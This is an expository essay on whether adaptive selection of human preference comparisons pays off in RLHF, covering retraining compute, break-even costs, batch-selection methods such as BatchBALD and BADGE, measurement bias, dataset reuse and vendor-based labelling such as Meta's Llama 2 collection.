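| Checking | Compare with the true game score | Test on held-out labels and read the output |

### The compute bill

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) timed reward-model training on 10,000 comparisons. A model with 2 billion parameters took 4,755 seconds (about 80 minutes) on one V100, a GPU from 2017. They used a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

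Training a larger model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. The table applies this rule to 50,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, on a GPU that sustains 125 trillion operations a second, which is realistic for an A100. The first two model sizes match OpenAI's reward models of 2019 and 2022, and the third is a larger, hypothetical model.

| Reward model | Train once at the end | Retrain 10 times | Retrain after every label |
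|---|---|---|---|
| 774 million parameters | 0.5 GPU-hours | 3 GPU-hours | 13,000 GPU-hours |
| 6 billion | 4 | 22 | 100,000 |
| 70 billion | 47 | 260 | 1,200,000 |

The figures in the last two columns apply if the team retrains from scratch after each round on all the labels collected so far. With R equal rounds, the first training run uses 1/R of the data, the second 2/R, and so on, so the total compute is (R + 1)/2 times that of training once on all the data. This is 5.5 times for ten rounds and about 25,000 times for 50,000 rounds.

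At $2 per GPU-hour, ten rounds of training the 6-billion-parameter model cost $44. Retraining it after every label would cost $200,000, almost as much as the labels at $5 each, and would take one GPU 11 years.

An ensemble multiplies these figures by the number of separately trained members. Training the policy also takes more computing resources than training a reward model. Dong and colleagues note that PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, needs four language models in memory at once: the policy, a copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a model that predicts future reward. But a team can run several rounds of selection on responses from the same policy and update only the reward model each time.

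### Idle labelers and engineers

Selecting comparisons one at a time would be too slow even if retraining were instant. At five minutes per comparison, labeling 50,000 in sequence would take 174 days of work around the clock. Forty people working in parallel could finish in 13 eight-hour days. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) gives the example of hiring a medical specialist to label a single MRI scan, waiting for the model to retrain, and then hiring another specialist for the next scan.

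With batches, labelers wait only between rounds. A company can shorten the wait by spreading the retraining over more GPUs, or avoid it by giving labelers another batch in the meantime. If the old model selected that batch, the selection will be slightly out of date. The company could also use the wait to collect the random comparisons it needs anyway for checking labelers.

Engineering time is harder to estimate. The live system of 2019 retrained its reward model 19 times during a run, and much of the difficulty was in getting its parts to work together. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that adaptive selection also makes it more expensive to compare training settings. Engineers can try twenty settings on the same randomly chosen labeled data, but under adaptive selection each setting leads the model to select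 different examples for labeling, so a fair comparison requires buying more labels.

### When selection pays for itself

Adaptive selection pays when the labels it saves are worth more than the extra scoring and the extra rounds:

net gain = (labels saved × price per label) − (labels bought × candidates per label × cost per candidate) − extra rounds × (cost per round + cost of delay per round)

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a company could buy 50,000 random labels at $5 each, or reach the same quality with 20% fewer by selecting what to label. To select, it scores 16 candidates for each label it buys, at $0.002 per candidate, and runs ten extra rounds at $3,000 each.

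| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Labels saved | 10,000 × $5 | $50,000 |
| Scoring | 40,000 × 16 × $0.002 | −$1,280 |
| Extra rounds | 10 × $3,000 | −$30,000 |
| **Net gain without delay** | | **$18,720** |
| Delay | 10 × $5,000 | −$50,000 |
| **Net gain with delay** | | **−$31,280** |

A delay cost of $5,000 is plausible. Forty labelers who take five minutes per comparison produce $2,400 worth of labels an hour, so $5,000 is about two hours of idle time for the whole group. The company breaks even at $1,872 per round, or about 45 minutes of idle time.

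If the full cost of delay is included, selection would have to save about 32% of the labels to break even. Melo and colleagues measured a saving of about 33% on Reddit summaries, so even their method would barely break even.

Scoring hardly affects the result. At $3 per GPU-hour, even the 20-fold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured for one selection rule adds only about 15 cents per cycle. The $3,000 per round matters much more. If the compute estimates above are roughly right, retraining a reward model is a small part of that, and the rest would pay for evaluation, engineers' time and any policy training.

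The company could also run fewer extra rounds. With six, it would gain $720 after paying for the delay, if selection still saved 20% of the labels. But fewer rounds mean larger batches, and selecting a large batch well is harder than selecting one pair.

### Near-copies at the top of the list

The simplest way to select a batch is to score every candidate pair and take the highest-scoring ones. This tends to pick many similar pairs, because if a model's uncertainty is high for one pair, it is usually high for similar pairs too. When Melo and colleagues selected batches of 320 Reddit comparisons this way, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Some prompts appeared more than ten times, with different summaries.

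Kirsch and colleagues designed BatchBALD to avoid this. It builds on an older score called BALD, which estimates how much information a label would give about which model in an ensemble is right. The score is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a prediction of 50% and 0.47 bits for 90% or 10%.

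Suppose four models predict the chance that a labeler will prefer the first summary in each of these pairs:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup post | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| Near-copy of the breakup post | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| Dog-training post | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.39 bits |

If the company can label two pairs, picking the two with the highest scores gives it both breakup posts. Their scores add up to 1.06 bits, but this counts some of the information twice. Either label helps show whether models 1 and 2 or models 3 and 4 are right, so the second label mostly repeats the first.

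BatchBALD builds the batch one pair at a time, without waiting for labels:

1. Pick the pair with the highest score. The two breakup posts tie, so take the first.
2. For each remaining pair, calculate how much its label and the labels on the pairs already in the batch would reveal together. The two breakup posts would give 0.74 bits. The breakup post and the dog-training post would give 0.92.
3. Add the pair with the highest joint total, which is the dog-training post.
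4. Repeat until the batch is full.

The near-copy adds only 0.21 bits to the batch, while the dog-training post adds its full 0.39 bits because it divides the models differently.

Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on images of handwritten digits. When they put three slightly different copies of every image in the pool and selected ten at a time, taking the ten top-scoring images did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still worked well. Without the copies, BatchBALD typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and top-score selection needed 250. BatchBALD's batches of ten did nearly as well as picking one image at a time, with a tenth as many retrainings.

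### Batches of hundreds or thousands

BatchBALD doesn't scale easily to the batches that companies buy. *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (2023) reports that selecting 5 images of digits took one minute and selecting 10 took 30 minutes. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) attributes the problem to the number of possible label combinations, which grows exponentially with batch size, and proposes an approximation. Comparisons are easier than digits because each has two possible results instead of ten, so ten comparisons have 1,024 combinations rather than 10 billion. But 320 comparisons still have far too many combinations to list, so a team would have to estimate the joint score from a sample.

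The size of the ensemble also limits how much the labels can reveal. At most, they identify which member is right, which is 2 bits of information for four models and 6.6 bits for a hundred. After a few dozen informative pairs, little is left to learn, and the rule can barely distinguish between the remaining candidates.

BADGE, the method that Ash and colleagues propose, avoids joint probabilities. For each candidate, it calculates how a label would change the model's final layer, assuming that the label matches the model's own prediction. The result is an arrow with a direction and a length. For a reward model whose final layer is linear, the length is

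(1 − p) × (size of the difference between the two responses' features)

where p is the predicted chance that the favored response wins. A pair at 50% has an arrow ten times as long as an equally different pair at 95%. BADGE picks the first pair at random. It picks each later pair with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its arrow and the nearest one already in the batch, so near-copies have almost no chance.

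For comparisons, a team would have to treat opposite arrows as the same. If a model gives the first response a 49% chance of winning in one pair and 51% in a near-copy of that pair, the predicted winners differ, so the two arrows point in opposite directions and look far apart.

Ash and colleagues tested BADGE and competing selection methods on images and other classification data, in batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative. Choosing the examples where the model was closest to a tie between labels worked well in the smaller batches but fell behind at 10,000. Choosing only for variety sometimes did worse than choosing at random. None of the tests involved human preferences.

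*Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) suggests a much simpler method that samples candidates at random but gives those with higher scores a better chance. In the paper's image tests, this method took far less time than BatchBALD or BADGE and performed about as well as BatchBALD. Melo and colleagues tried three versions of it on the summary comparisons, but their own rule beat them all. That rule keeps prompts varied within a batch just by updating a count of similar prompts, so even large batches take little computation. For most of the experiment, nearly every prompt in a batch was distinct.

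### Small heads on frozen features

A team can also reduce the compute each round needs by retraining only part of the reward model. It runs every response through a language model once, stores the resulting features, and trains only a small network, called a head, to turn them into scores. The features never need recalculating because the language model stays frozen.

Sun and colleagues trained such a head, with fewer than 0.6 million parameters, on 10,000 comparisons in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. This was about 170 times faster than training their 2-billion-parameter model on a GPU. The 2017 reward models were even smaller, but a team could also retrain a head of this size while people answer.

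Melo and colleagues used an ensemble of heads on frozen models with 7 to 140 billion parameters. Each experiment ran 75 rounds of 320 labels and took about a day on one A100, or roughly 20 minutes a round. Extracting the features took a few hours for the smallest model and about four days for the larger ones, but they had to do it only once. They call frequent updates prohibitively expensive, but the 75 updates in each experiment cost about $50 of GPU time, not counting feature extraction.

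*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) similarly describes several ways of estimating uncertainty as "generally computationally prohibitive" for large language models. One of them is the epistemic neural network, which Asghari and colleagues later used on a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Their hundred uncertainty heads added well under 5% to its parameters.

Small heads can be less accurate, though. Sun and colleagues found that the heads matched the 2-billion-parameter model on harmlessness comparisons but did worse on helpfulness, where the larger model gained more from better and more plentiful labels. With few or very noisy labels, the heads did as well or better. The labels in these tests came from another reward model, so the results may differ with human labels.

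A company could avoid this trade-off by selecting comparisons with a small head and training a full reward model on them at the end. Shen and colleagues do something similar, selecting comparisons using only the reward model's final linear layer. But pairs that are informative for a small head may be less informative for the full model. Melo and colleagues evaluated only the heads, so their 33% saving may not carry over to a full reward model or to the policy.

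Asghari and colleagues saved compute in another way, by continuing to train the existing reward model and policy on each new batch instead of restarting from the original weights. Continuous updating introduces a new risk, because earlier systems of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response.

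In the break-even example, faster updates matter mainly because labelers spend less time waiting. If each round kept 40 labelers idle for 20 minutes, the delay would cost $800 instead of $5,000. Ten extra rounds would then leave the company about $40,000 ahead, before paying for engineers' time and evaluation.

### Cost as a reason for random batches

Having to retrain the reward model after each comparison is a strong reason not to choose comparisons one at a time. With a large model, the retraining would take a company months, and the compute could cost as much as the labels.

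The cost of retraining is a much weaker reason for filling batches at random. A company that already retrains every week, as Anthropic did in 2022, can use its latest reward model to select each batch without extra rounds. In the example, that leaves a gain of $48,720 before engineering costs, and saving 1% of the labels would pay for the scoring.

Laboratories have said little about whether the cost of retraining influenced their choice of random batches. The 2018 Atari team dropped its ensemble partly because it slowed updates. The team also reported that the ensemble was no better than random selection. That problem is more serious for a company that already works in rounds, because cheaper retraining can't help a selection rule that doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

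## 2022 to 2026: Comparisons are kept and reused

The break-even calculation valued a label only by how much it improves the next reward model, but a company that keeps its labels may use them for years. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) states, "Annotated data often outlives models." If the comparisons useful for training later models differ from those selected using today's model, random sampling has an advantage that the calculation left out.

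### Uses for old comparisons

Teams regularly reuse their own labels, as OpenAI did in 2019 and Anthropic did in 2022 when they retrained reward models on both old and new comparisons. Researchers also need fixed data to compare training methods. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a version of DPO against about ten alternatives on the public dataset UltraFeedback. They copied the scores for several of these alternatives from an earlier paper that had used the same data.

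Old labels can be audited too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which NVIDIA hired two vendors. When the team plotted the finished labels, they found that one vendor's workers had mostly called a response "better", while the other's ratings clustered near a tie. The vendors might have trained their workers differently, or the second might have received easier prompts. The labels can't show which explanation is right, because one vendor handled all the multilingual prompts and the other handled everything else. Sending both vendors the same random set of prompts would have settled the question.

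### Public datasets in later work

Anthropic released the comparisons from its 2022 assistant project as HH-RLHF. Other teams have since used them for purposes Anthropic could hardly have planned. Zhao and Jun used them as the pool to test their selection rule. NVIDIA trained a model on HH-RLHF and another public dataset to write the earlier turns of conversations in the HelpSteer2 dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

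UltraFeedback replaced the labelers with GPT-4. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), UltraFeedback's rule is to draw four responses to each prompt at random, have the AI judge score them, and pair the best with a random one of the other three. The paper lists Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open models trained on UltraFeedback or similar data.

| Dataset | Released | Size | How the team chose prompts | Who judged |
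|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Labelers chatted about what they liked, or tried to provoke harm | People |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 60,000 prompts | From several existing collections | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,681 pairs | Evenly across about 1,000 topics, with extra weight on the most complex prompts | At least three people per response |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 pairs | By language, or by topic and complexity | Three to five people per pair |

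None of these is a simple random sample of what people ask chatbots. NVIDIA gave rare and common topics equal shares of HelpSteer2. But it set those shares in advance and didn't use a reward model's uncertainty to choose pairs, so the dataset still counts as random in the sense used here.

HelpSteer2 is also part of two later datasets, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference. NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2's ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity to train reward models, but *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) turned them into a test of whether a model can adapt to people who weigh those qualities differently.

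### How selection skews a measurement

Researchers can use a random sample of comparisons to estimate quantities for the whole set of prompts it came from, such as how often a reward model predicts labelers' choices. They can't do this directly with an adaptively selected sample, because it contains too many of the pairs that were hard for one model.

Suppose 90% of customers' prompts are easy for a company's reward model, A, and 10% are hard, but a selection rule based on A's uncertainty fills 80% of a batch with hard prompts. The company then uses the batch to compare A with a new reward model, B.

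| | Accuracy on easy prompts | Accuracy on hard prompts | Accuracy on customers' prompts | Accuracy on the selected batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 67% |
| Model B | 90% | 75% | 88.5% | 78% |

The batch makes both models look worse than they are and puts them in the wrong order. A loses because the batch concentrates on A's weak spots. The company may well want to give hard prompts more weight than their frequency would, but then it should choose that weight itself rather than leave it to a rule designed for another purpose.

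### Reweighting and its limits

The usual correction is to weight each comparison by the inverse of its probability of being selected. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) describes a selection method based on this idea. The method labels each item with a chosen probability P and gives each labeled item a weight of 1/P.

Say the company's pool has 9,000 easy prompts and 1,000 hard ones, and it wants 200 easy and 800 hard labels. An easy prompt then has a 1 in 45 chance of selection and a weight of 45. A hard one has a 4 in 5 chance and a weight of 1.25. Model A's weighted accuracy is

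(200 × 45 × 0.95 + 800 × 1.25 × 0.60) / (200 × 45 + 800 × 1.25) = 91.5%

which is correct. But the 200 easy labels now make up 90% of the estimate, so it has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 0.9. For this purpose, the 1,000 selected labels are worth only about 400 random ones.

The weights get more complicated when a team picks items from a fixed pool one after another, since each pick changes the chances of the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that the following weight removes the bias:

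weight = 1 + ((N − M) / (N − m)) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels the team will collect, and q is the probability of choosing this item as the m-th pick. If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, the weight is 1. With a pool of 10,000 items and 1,000 labels to collect, a first pick that was twice as likely as average gets a weight of 0.55, and one that was half as likely gets 1.9.

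Weighting cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of being picked, and a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs excludes most of the pool in this way. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time, or turning the scores into selection probabilities. A team also has to record the probabilities when it selects the pairs, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

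These corrections are meant for measurement and can do harm when used in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that reweighting helped simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or harmful for neural networks, where the skew toward informative examples sometimes improved results on new data.

Setting aside some random comparisons for testing is a much simpler way to fix the measurement problem. NVIDIA reserved 5% of HelpSteer2 this way. Zhao and Jun kept 1,000 prompts out of the pool their rule selected from. At $5 a label, 1,000 random test comparisons cost $5,000, or 2% of the budget for 50,000 comparisons.

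A random test set measures how accurate the reward model is, but not whether selection made it more accurate. To find that out, a company also has to buy a second training set of random comparisons and train a reward model on it. Lowell and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of adaptive selection. A small trial wouldn't fully solve the problem, because in their experiments adaptive selection's early lead over random sampling didn't always last.

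### Data selected for one model and used by another

Lowell and colleagues tested what happens when one model selects the data and a different model learns from it. They used four text-classification datasets and three kinds of model: a support vector machine (SVM) that used only word counts, and two neural networks (a CNN and an LSTM). For each model, they started with a random 2.5% of the pool and repeatedly added labels for the texts it classified with the least confidence. They then trained each kind of model on the texts selected using each of the others. They ran the same test with models that find names of people and places in text.

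The table shows some of the results once 20% of the pool had labels, averaged over ten runs. The last row is a score that combines missed names and false alarms, and the other rows are percentages correct.

| Task and model trained | Random data | Data it selected itself | Data another model selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 67.2 | 67.0 | 65.1 (SVM), 65.8 (CNN) |
| Product reviews, CNN | 74.1 | 74.8 | 74.5 (SVM), 71.5 (LSTM) |
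| Opinion or fact, CNN | 87.9 | 88.4 | 87.6 (SVM), 88.6 (LSTM) |
| Finding names, older statistical model | 77.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 (neural network) |

In classification, models beat random sampling 60.9% of the time when trained on data they had selected themselves, but only 37.5% of the time when trained on data another model had selected. When finding names, they generally beat random sampling with either kind of data.

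This is a reason for caution, but a company's successive reward models are much more alike than a word-counting SVM and an LSTM. The percentages also give a loss of 0.1 points the same weight as a loss of 3 points.

van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, make a more general argument. With a fixed budget, extra labels in one region mean fewer in another, so a learner that depends on the neglected region would do better with random data. Reweighting can restore the right averages, but it can't supply the missing detail. They conclude that no adaptively selected dataset can be reusable by every learner. That seems right, but a company needs its data to work only for the models it will actually train next, and the argument doesn't say whether those will depend on the neglected region.

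Evidence from preference data is more limited. Gao and colleagues measured how hard each comparison was by training a model with DPO on half of a dataset and computing the loss on the other half. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test comparisons in much the same order, which suggests that data chosen for one model would often suit another. However, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when trained on data ranked by a 3-billion-parameter model than on data it had ranked itself.

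Gao and colleagues also found that larger models could use harder comparisons. On a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons, a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64%, and a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest 81%. A team that had bought only the comparisons that suited the smaller model would have had to buy more for the larger one. Because Gao and colleagues were filtering comparisons that already had labels, they could choose a different cutoff for each model. A broad dataset has this advantage even if no one uses it to measure anything.

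How useful selected pairs are can depend as much on the training method as on the model. Using an AI judge, Melikidze and colleagues found that the most uncertain pairs were about as good as random pairs for training a separate reward model, but improved a DPO policy only about a third as much.

### How comparisons go stale

All of this assumes that old comparisons are still worth training on. If they aren't, a company has little reason to protect their value for later models.

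Comparisons become outdated because policies stop making the mistakes the comparisons are about. NVIDIA's original HelpSteer data from 2023 and its 2024 successor show this. Responses in the 2024 data averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so incoherence rarely decided which response was better. From the first dataset to the second, the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. A reward model trained on the older data would learn relatively more about spotting incoherent answers and less about spotting incorrect ones.

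Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that datasets such as HH-RLHF "need to be updated" as models improve. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 comparisons. The model scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2 and 73.9% with HH-RLHF, though the latter is more than ten times as large. Age is only part of the explanation, because the model scored 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which was a year and a half newer than HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2 also had several labelers per response and much stricter checks.

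In the textbook, Lambert describes a working assumption in the field that the best comparisons are on-policy, meaning that the current policy or a closely related model generated the responses. Lambert adds that the need for such data "is not well documented", and that teams probably waste millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a final model.

### What fresh labels gained

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, tested fresh labels directly. They write that teams usually collect preferences in advance because of the "financial cost and complexity" of getting them from people, so they used an AI judge instead. At each training step:

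1. The current policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. A large version of PaLM 2 chose the better response in each pair.
3. DPO updated the policy on those choices.

As a baseline, they trained the same policy with DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons. Human raters then judged the best policy from each method.

| Task | Preferred the policy with fresh labels | Tie | Preferred the policy with fixed labels |
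|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

These gains are much larger than those of the live system of 2019, but the source of the labels changed along with their freshness, and the source clearly mattered. When Guo and colleagues replaced the large judge with one as small as the policy, the average quality rating for summaries fell from 3.95 out of 5 to 3.41. Although the small judge's labels were fresh, this was no better than the 3.46 scored by the policy trained on fixed human labels.

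The number of labels differed too. On summaries, the policy with fresh labels overtook the policy with fixed labels after about 4,000 steps, when the judge had labeled 512,000 pairs. The policy with fixed labels got sharply worse at around step 3,500. If it was training on the 92,858 comparisons in OpenAI's public set, it had gone through them almost five times by then, so repetition as well as staleness may have contributed to the decline.

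Nobody did this with people because that volume would take too much time and money. At five minutes and $5 each, 512,000 comparisons would keep 40 labelers busy for about six months and cost $2.6 million.

Studies from 2025 suggest that on-policy comparisons matter less than this experiment implies. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) trained on altered versions of UltraFeedback and concluded that on-policy data might not always be essential, and that the quality of the preferred responses matters more. NVIDIA trained a reward model on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference and used it to improve Llama 3.3 70B, although no Llama model had written any of the responses. Llama's score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. NVIDIA didn't try on-policy comparisons, which might have raised the score further.

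NVIDIA's method may have helped because the policy generated new responses throughout training and the reward model scored them, so only the labels were old. In DPO on a fixed dataset, the responses are old too. So a company that trains a separate reward model can probably keep using its comparisons for longer.

### How far reuse explains random sampling

None of these teams gives reuse as its reason for not selecting by uncertainty. NVIDIA says it spread HelpSteer2's prompts across topics to make them diverse. Reuse also doesn't fit the chronology well, because OpenAI was already drawing comparisons at random in 2019, when it expected to need new labels throughout each run. The same team recommended active learning for later batches.

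Reuse explains random collection better for public datasets than for private ones. NVIDIA can't know which models other people will train on HelpSteer3-Preference, so pairs chosen to suit its own reward model might not help those models much. A company that buys comparisons for its next policy knows roughly what that policy will be, and expects much of the data to be outdated within a few model generations. Selected comparisons may become outdated faster than random ones, because the gaps they were meant to fill will close, but that matters less if the company was going to replace them anyway.

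Even a company that plans to reuse its data needs only some of it to be random. A few thousand random comparisons are enough for testing reward models and checking labelers. Prompts also stay useful longer than comparisons, because a new policy can generate new responses to them, as Guo and colleagues' policy did with prompts from 2020 and 2022. A company could keep a broad random pool of prompts for years and still use each new reward model to choose which pairs of responses to label.

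## 2023 to 2026: Weekly batches bought from vendors

A company can use a reward model to choose next week's comparisons only if someone is free to label them, and a company without its own labelers depends on a vendor for that. Papers usually describe the finished dataset and not how it was bought, but the chapter on preference data in Lambert's textbook follows a purchase from finding a vendor to the last delivery. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert also recalls commissioning human data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. This is one buyer's experience, and Lambert notes that larger contracts can look very different.

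### From contract to last delivery

Lambert's example is a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $5 per comparison, it would buy 100,000 comparisons, or about 17,000 a week. If each comparison takes five minutes, a week's batch is full-time work for 35 people. Vendors are short of labelers, so they favor customers with large budgets or well-known names.

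Adaptive selection is meant mainly to reduce the number of labels a company needs. But a company that has already committed to buying $500,000 worth of labels gets no refund for the ones it doesn't need, so it can't save money until its next contract. Adaptive selection can still improve the data it gets under the current one.

The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, long documents that set priorities and cover awkward cases. The writers have to guess which cases will come up. A rule that picks prompts unlike any the reward model has seen will tend to pick ones the instructions don't cover, and labelers will have to guess or stop to ask. Random batches contain fewer such prompts.

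Buyers have to book labelers with scarce skills, such as mathematics or programming, weeks ahead. Lambert compares this to how laboratories schedule jobs on their computing clusters, and warns that buyers often can't postpone delivery of the data. Suppose a company has booked 20 programmers and 15 general labelers, and in week three its reward model's predictions turn out to be least certain on medical questions, but no doctors are available. The company can still choose the most informative coding pairs for the programmers, but it can't move their hours to medicine. The schedule therefore limits the choice of subject much more than the choice of comparisons within a subject.

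The buyer uses the first deliveries to check whether labelers have understood the task, and expects to throw away a larger share of these batches than of later ones. A selection rule is unreliable at this stage because the reward model has been trained on few relevant labels, some of them wrong. Selecting harder pairs would also lower agreement while the buyer is using it to check the labelers. The buyer could draw the first two batches at random and start selecting in week three, but by then a third of the contract would be over.

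Lambert hopes to see the data improving the model by week four or five. A team new to this may miss that target and have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust. A faulty selection rule could also waste the remaining weeks, whereas it is hard to make a serious mistake with a random batch. For a first-time buyer, this risk is probably a better reason to avoid selection than anything in the contract.

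### Stored responses and live models

How hard selection is also depends on when the model writes the responses. A company can generate them all in advance and send the vendor a file. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used responses from 17 models that were popular when labeling began in August 2024, with two different models answering each prompt. Or the company can keep its model online and have labelers write prompts and judge the responses as they arrive.

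| | Stored responses | Live responses |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | A collection the company already has | Usually the labeler |
| When the model must be online | While it generates the file | Whenever anyone is working |
| What a rule can choose | Prompts and pairs | Which responses to show |
| Time available to choose | Hours or days | Seconds |
| Age of the responses | As old as the file | New |

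Generating responses live suits conversations of several turns, because what a labeler writes next depends on the model's last answer. But selecting a pair then makes the labeler wait while the model generates, for example, 16 responses to choose from instead of the two that a random pair needs.

micro1, a vendor, describes both arrangements on its website and warns that a live model brings extra operating work. It also describes a third, in which labels go back into training in near real time, with higher engineering costs. A vendor's website can't show how many customers buy this, but it does suggest that a company could at least ask for continuous labeling.

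### How Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2

Meta's purchase for Llama 2 was much larger than Lambert's example. *Llama 2* lists 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons. Meta didn't disclose the price, but Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimates it at $6 million to $10 million, or about $4 to $7 per comparison. That estimate extrapolates from prices in public contracts, so it isn't independent evidence of what Meta paid.

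The last column below assumes five minutes per comparison and a 40-hour week.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average length of conversation and response, in tokens | Full-time labelers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 | 12 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 | 103 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 | 285 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 | 520 |

The batches grew because Meta kept adding labelers and the existing ones got faster. More than half of the comparisons came in the last four weeks. New labelers had to pass four tests, including one that required them to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. A workforce like this takes time to build, which helps explain why vendors want to know in advance what work is coming.

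Each labeler wrote a prompt, saw two responses, and chose one. They also marked whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta used single pairs rather than longer rankings mainly to collect as many different prompts as possible. The two responses came from different versions of the model, and Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Both steps made the pairs more varied without using the reward model's uncertainty.

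Labelers wrote the prompts themselves, so Meta had no stored pool to select from and could only steer what they wrote. They began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to more complex ones that taught the model new skills. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes closer steering for Llama 3. After each round, Meta made the prompts harder, targeting areas where the model lagged, and it asked people for prompts on mathematical skills where the model did badly. This comes close to adaptive selection, but people chose broad areas based on the model's visible failures, and no rule scored individual pairs.

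### More near-ties as the model improved

Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that labelers marked as negligibly better or unsure rose sharply, while the share marked as significantly better fell. *Llama 2* attributes this to better models, which more often wrote two equally good responses. Harder prompts may also have contributed, since two failed answers can be hard to rank too.

The final reward model for helpfulness did little better than chance on the closest pairs:

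| Labeler's rating of the preferred response | Reward model agreed with the labeler |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

As with Anthropic's later data, the rise in near-ties means adaptive selection can save fewer labels. At InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate, replacing every pair with a perfect tie would have given at most 1.8 times as much information per label. At 60% agreement, the limit would be 1.25 times.

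But labelers do split evenly on some pairs with predictions near 50%, so the reward model's prediction is already right. As such pairs become common, choosing pairs with predictions near 50% works less well, and a rule that could recognize and skip the pairs already predicted correctly would become more useful.

Meta dealt with near-ties after paying for them. For Llama 2, it changed the reward model's loss to require a wider gap between scores when the labeler's preference was strong, with no extra gap for near-ties. For Llama 3, it discarded pairs with similar responses before training. If a company pays $5 per comparison and discards 40%, each usable comparison costs $8.33. If it could identify half of those pairs in advance and not buy them, the cost would fall to $6.67.

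That rule would avoid near-ties, which most adaptive selection methods favor. It could backfire if near-ties are useful, as the least confident labels were in OpenAI's summarization project.

Meta's non-adaptive batches remained useful despite the near-ties. *Llama 2* reports that the reward model's accuracy was still rising as the weekly data accumulated. When asked on the Latent Space podcast in 2024 whether he now knew how much annotation was enough, Thomas Scialom, who led the project, said only that the gains hadn't leveled off yet. Meta could keep improving its models without selecting pairs, though selected pairs might have worked better.

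### Choosing next week's batch

Vendors' schedules help explain why companies work in rounds. In a 2024 Interconnects post, Lambert called the repeated rounds of preference training at Meta and NVIDIA "mostly a practicality". Vendors deliver data in rounds, and small training runs show a team early whether it is on track. Neither reason affects which pairs go into each round.

If Meta had used its reward model to choose the responses for batch 14, it would have had to choose them while labelers were still working on batch 13. Meta could therefore have trained the reward model only on the first 12 batches, which contained 82% of the comparisons collected before batch 14 began.

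Meta would also have had time to retrain the reward model. By the same rule of thumb, training a 70-billion-parameter reward model on all 1.4 million comparisons takes about 2,100 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on 64 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $4,200, while the labels in batch 14 would cost $1.2 million at $5 each. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions over the whole project, so the policy didn't change every week.

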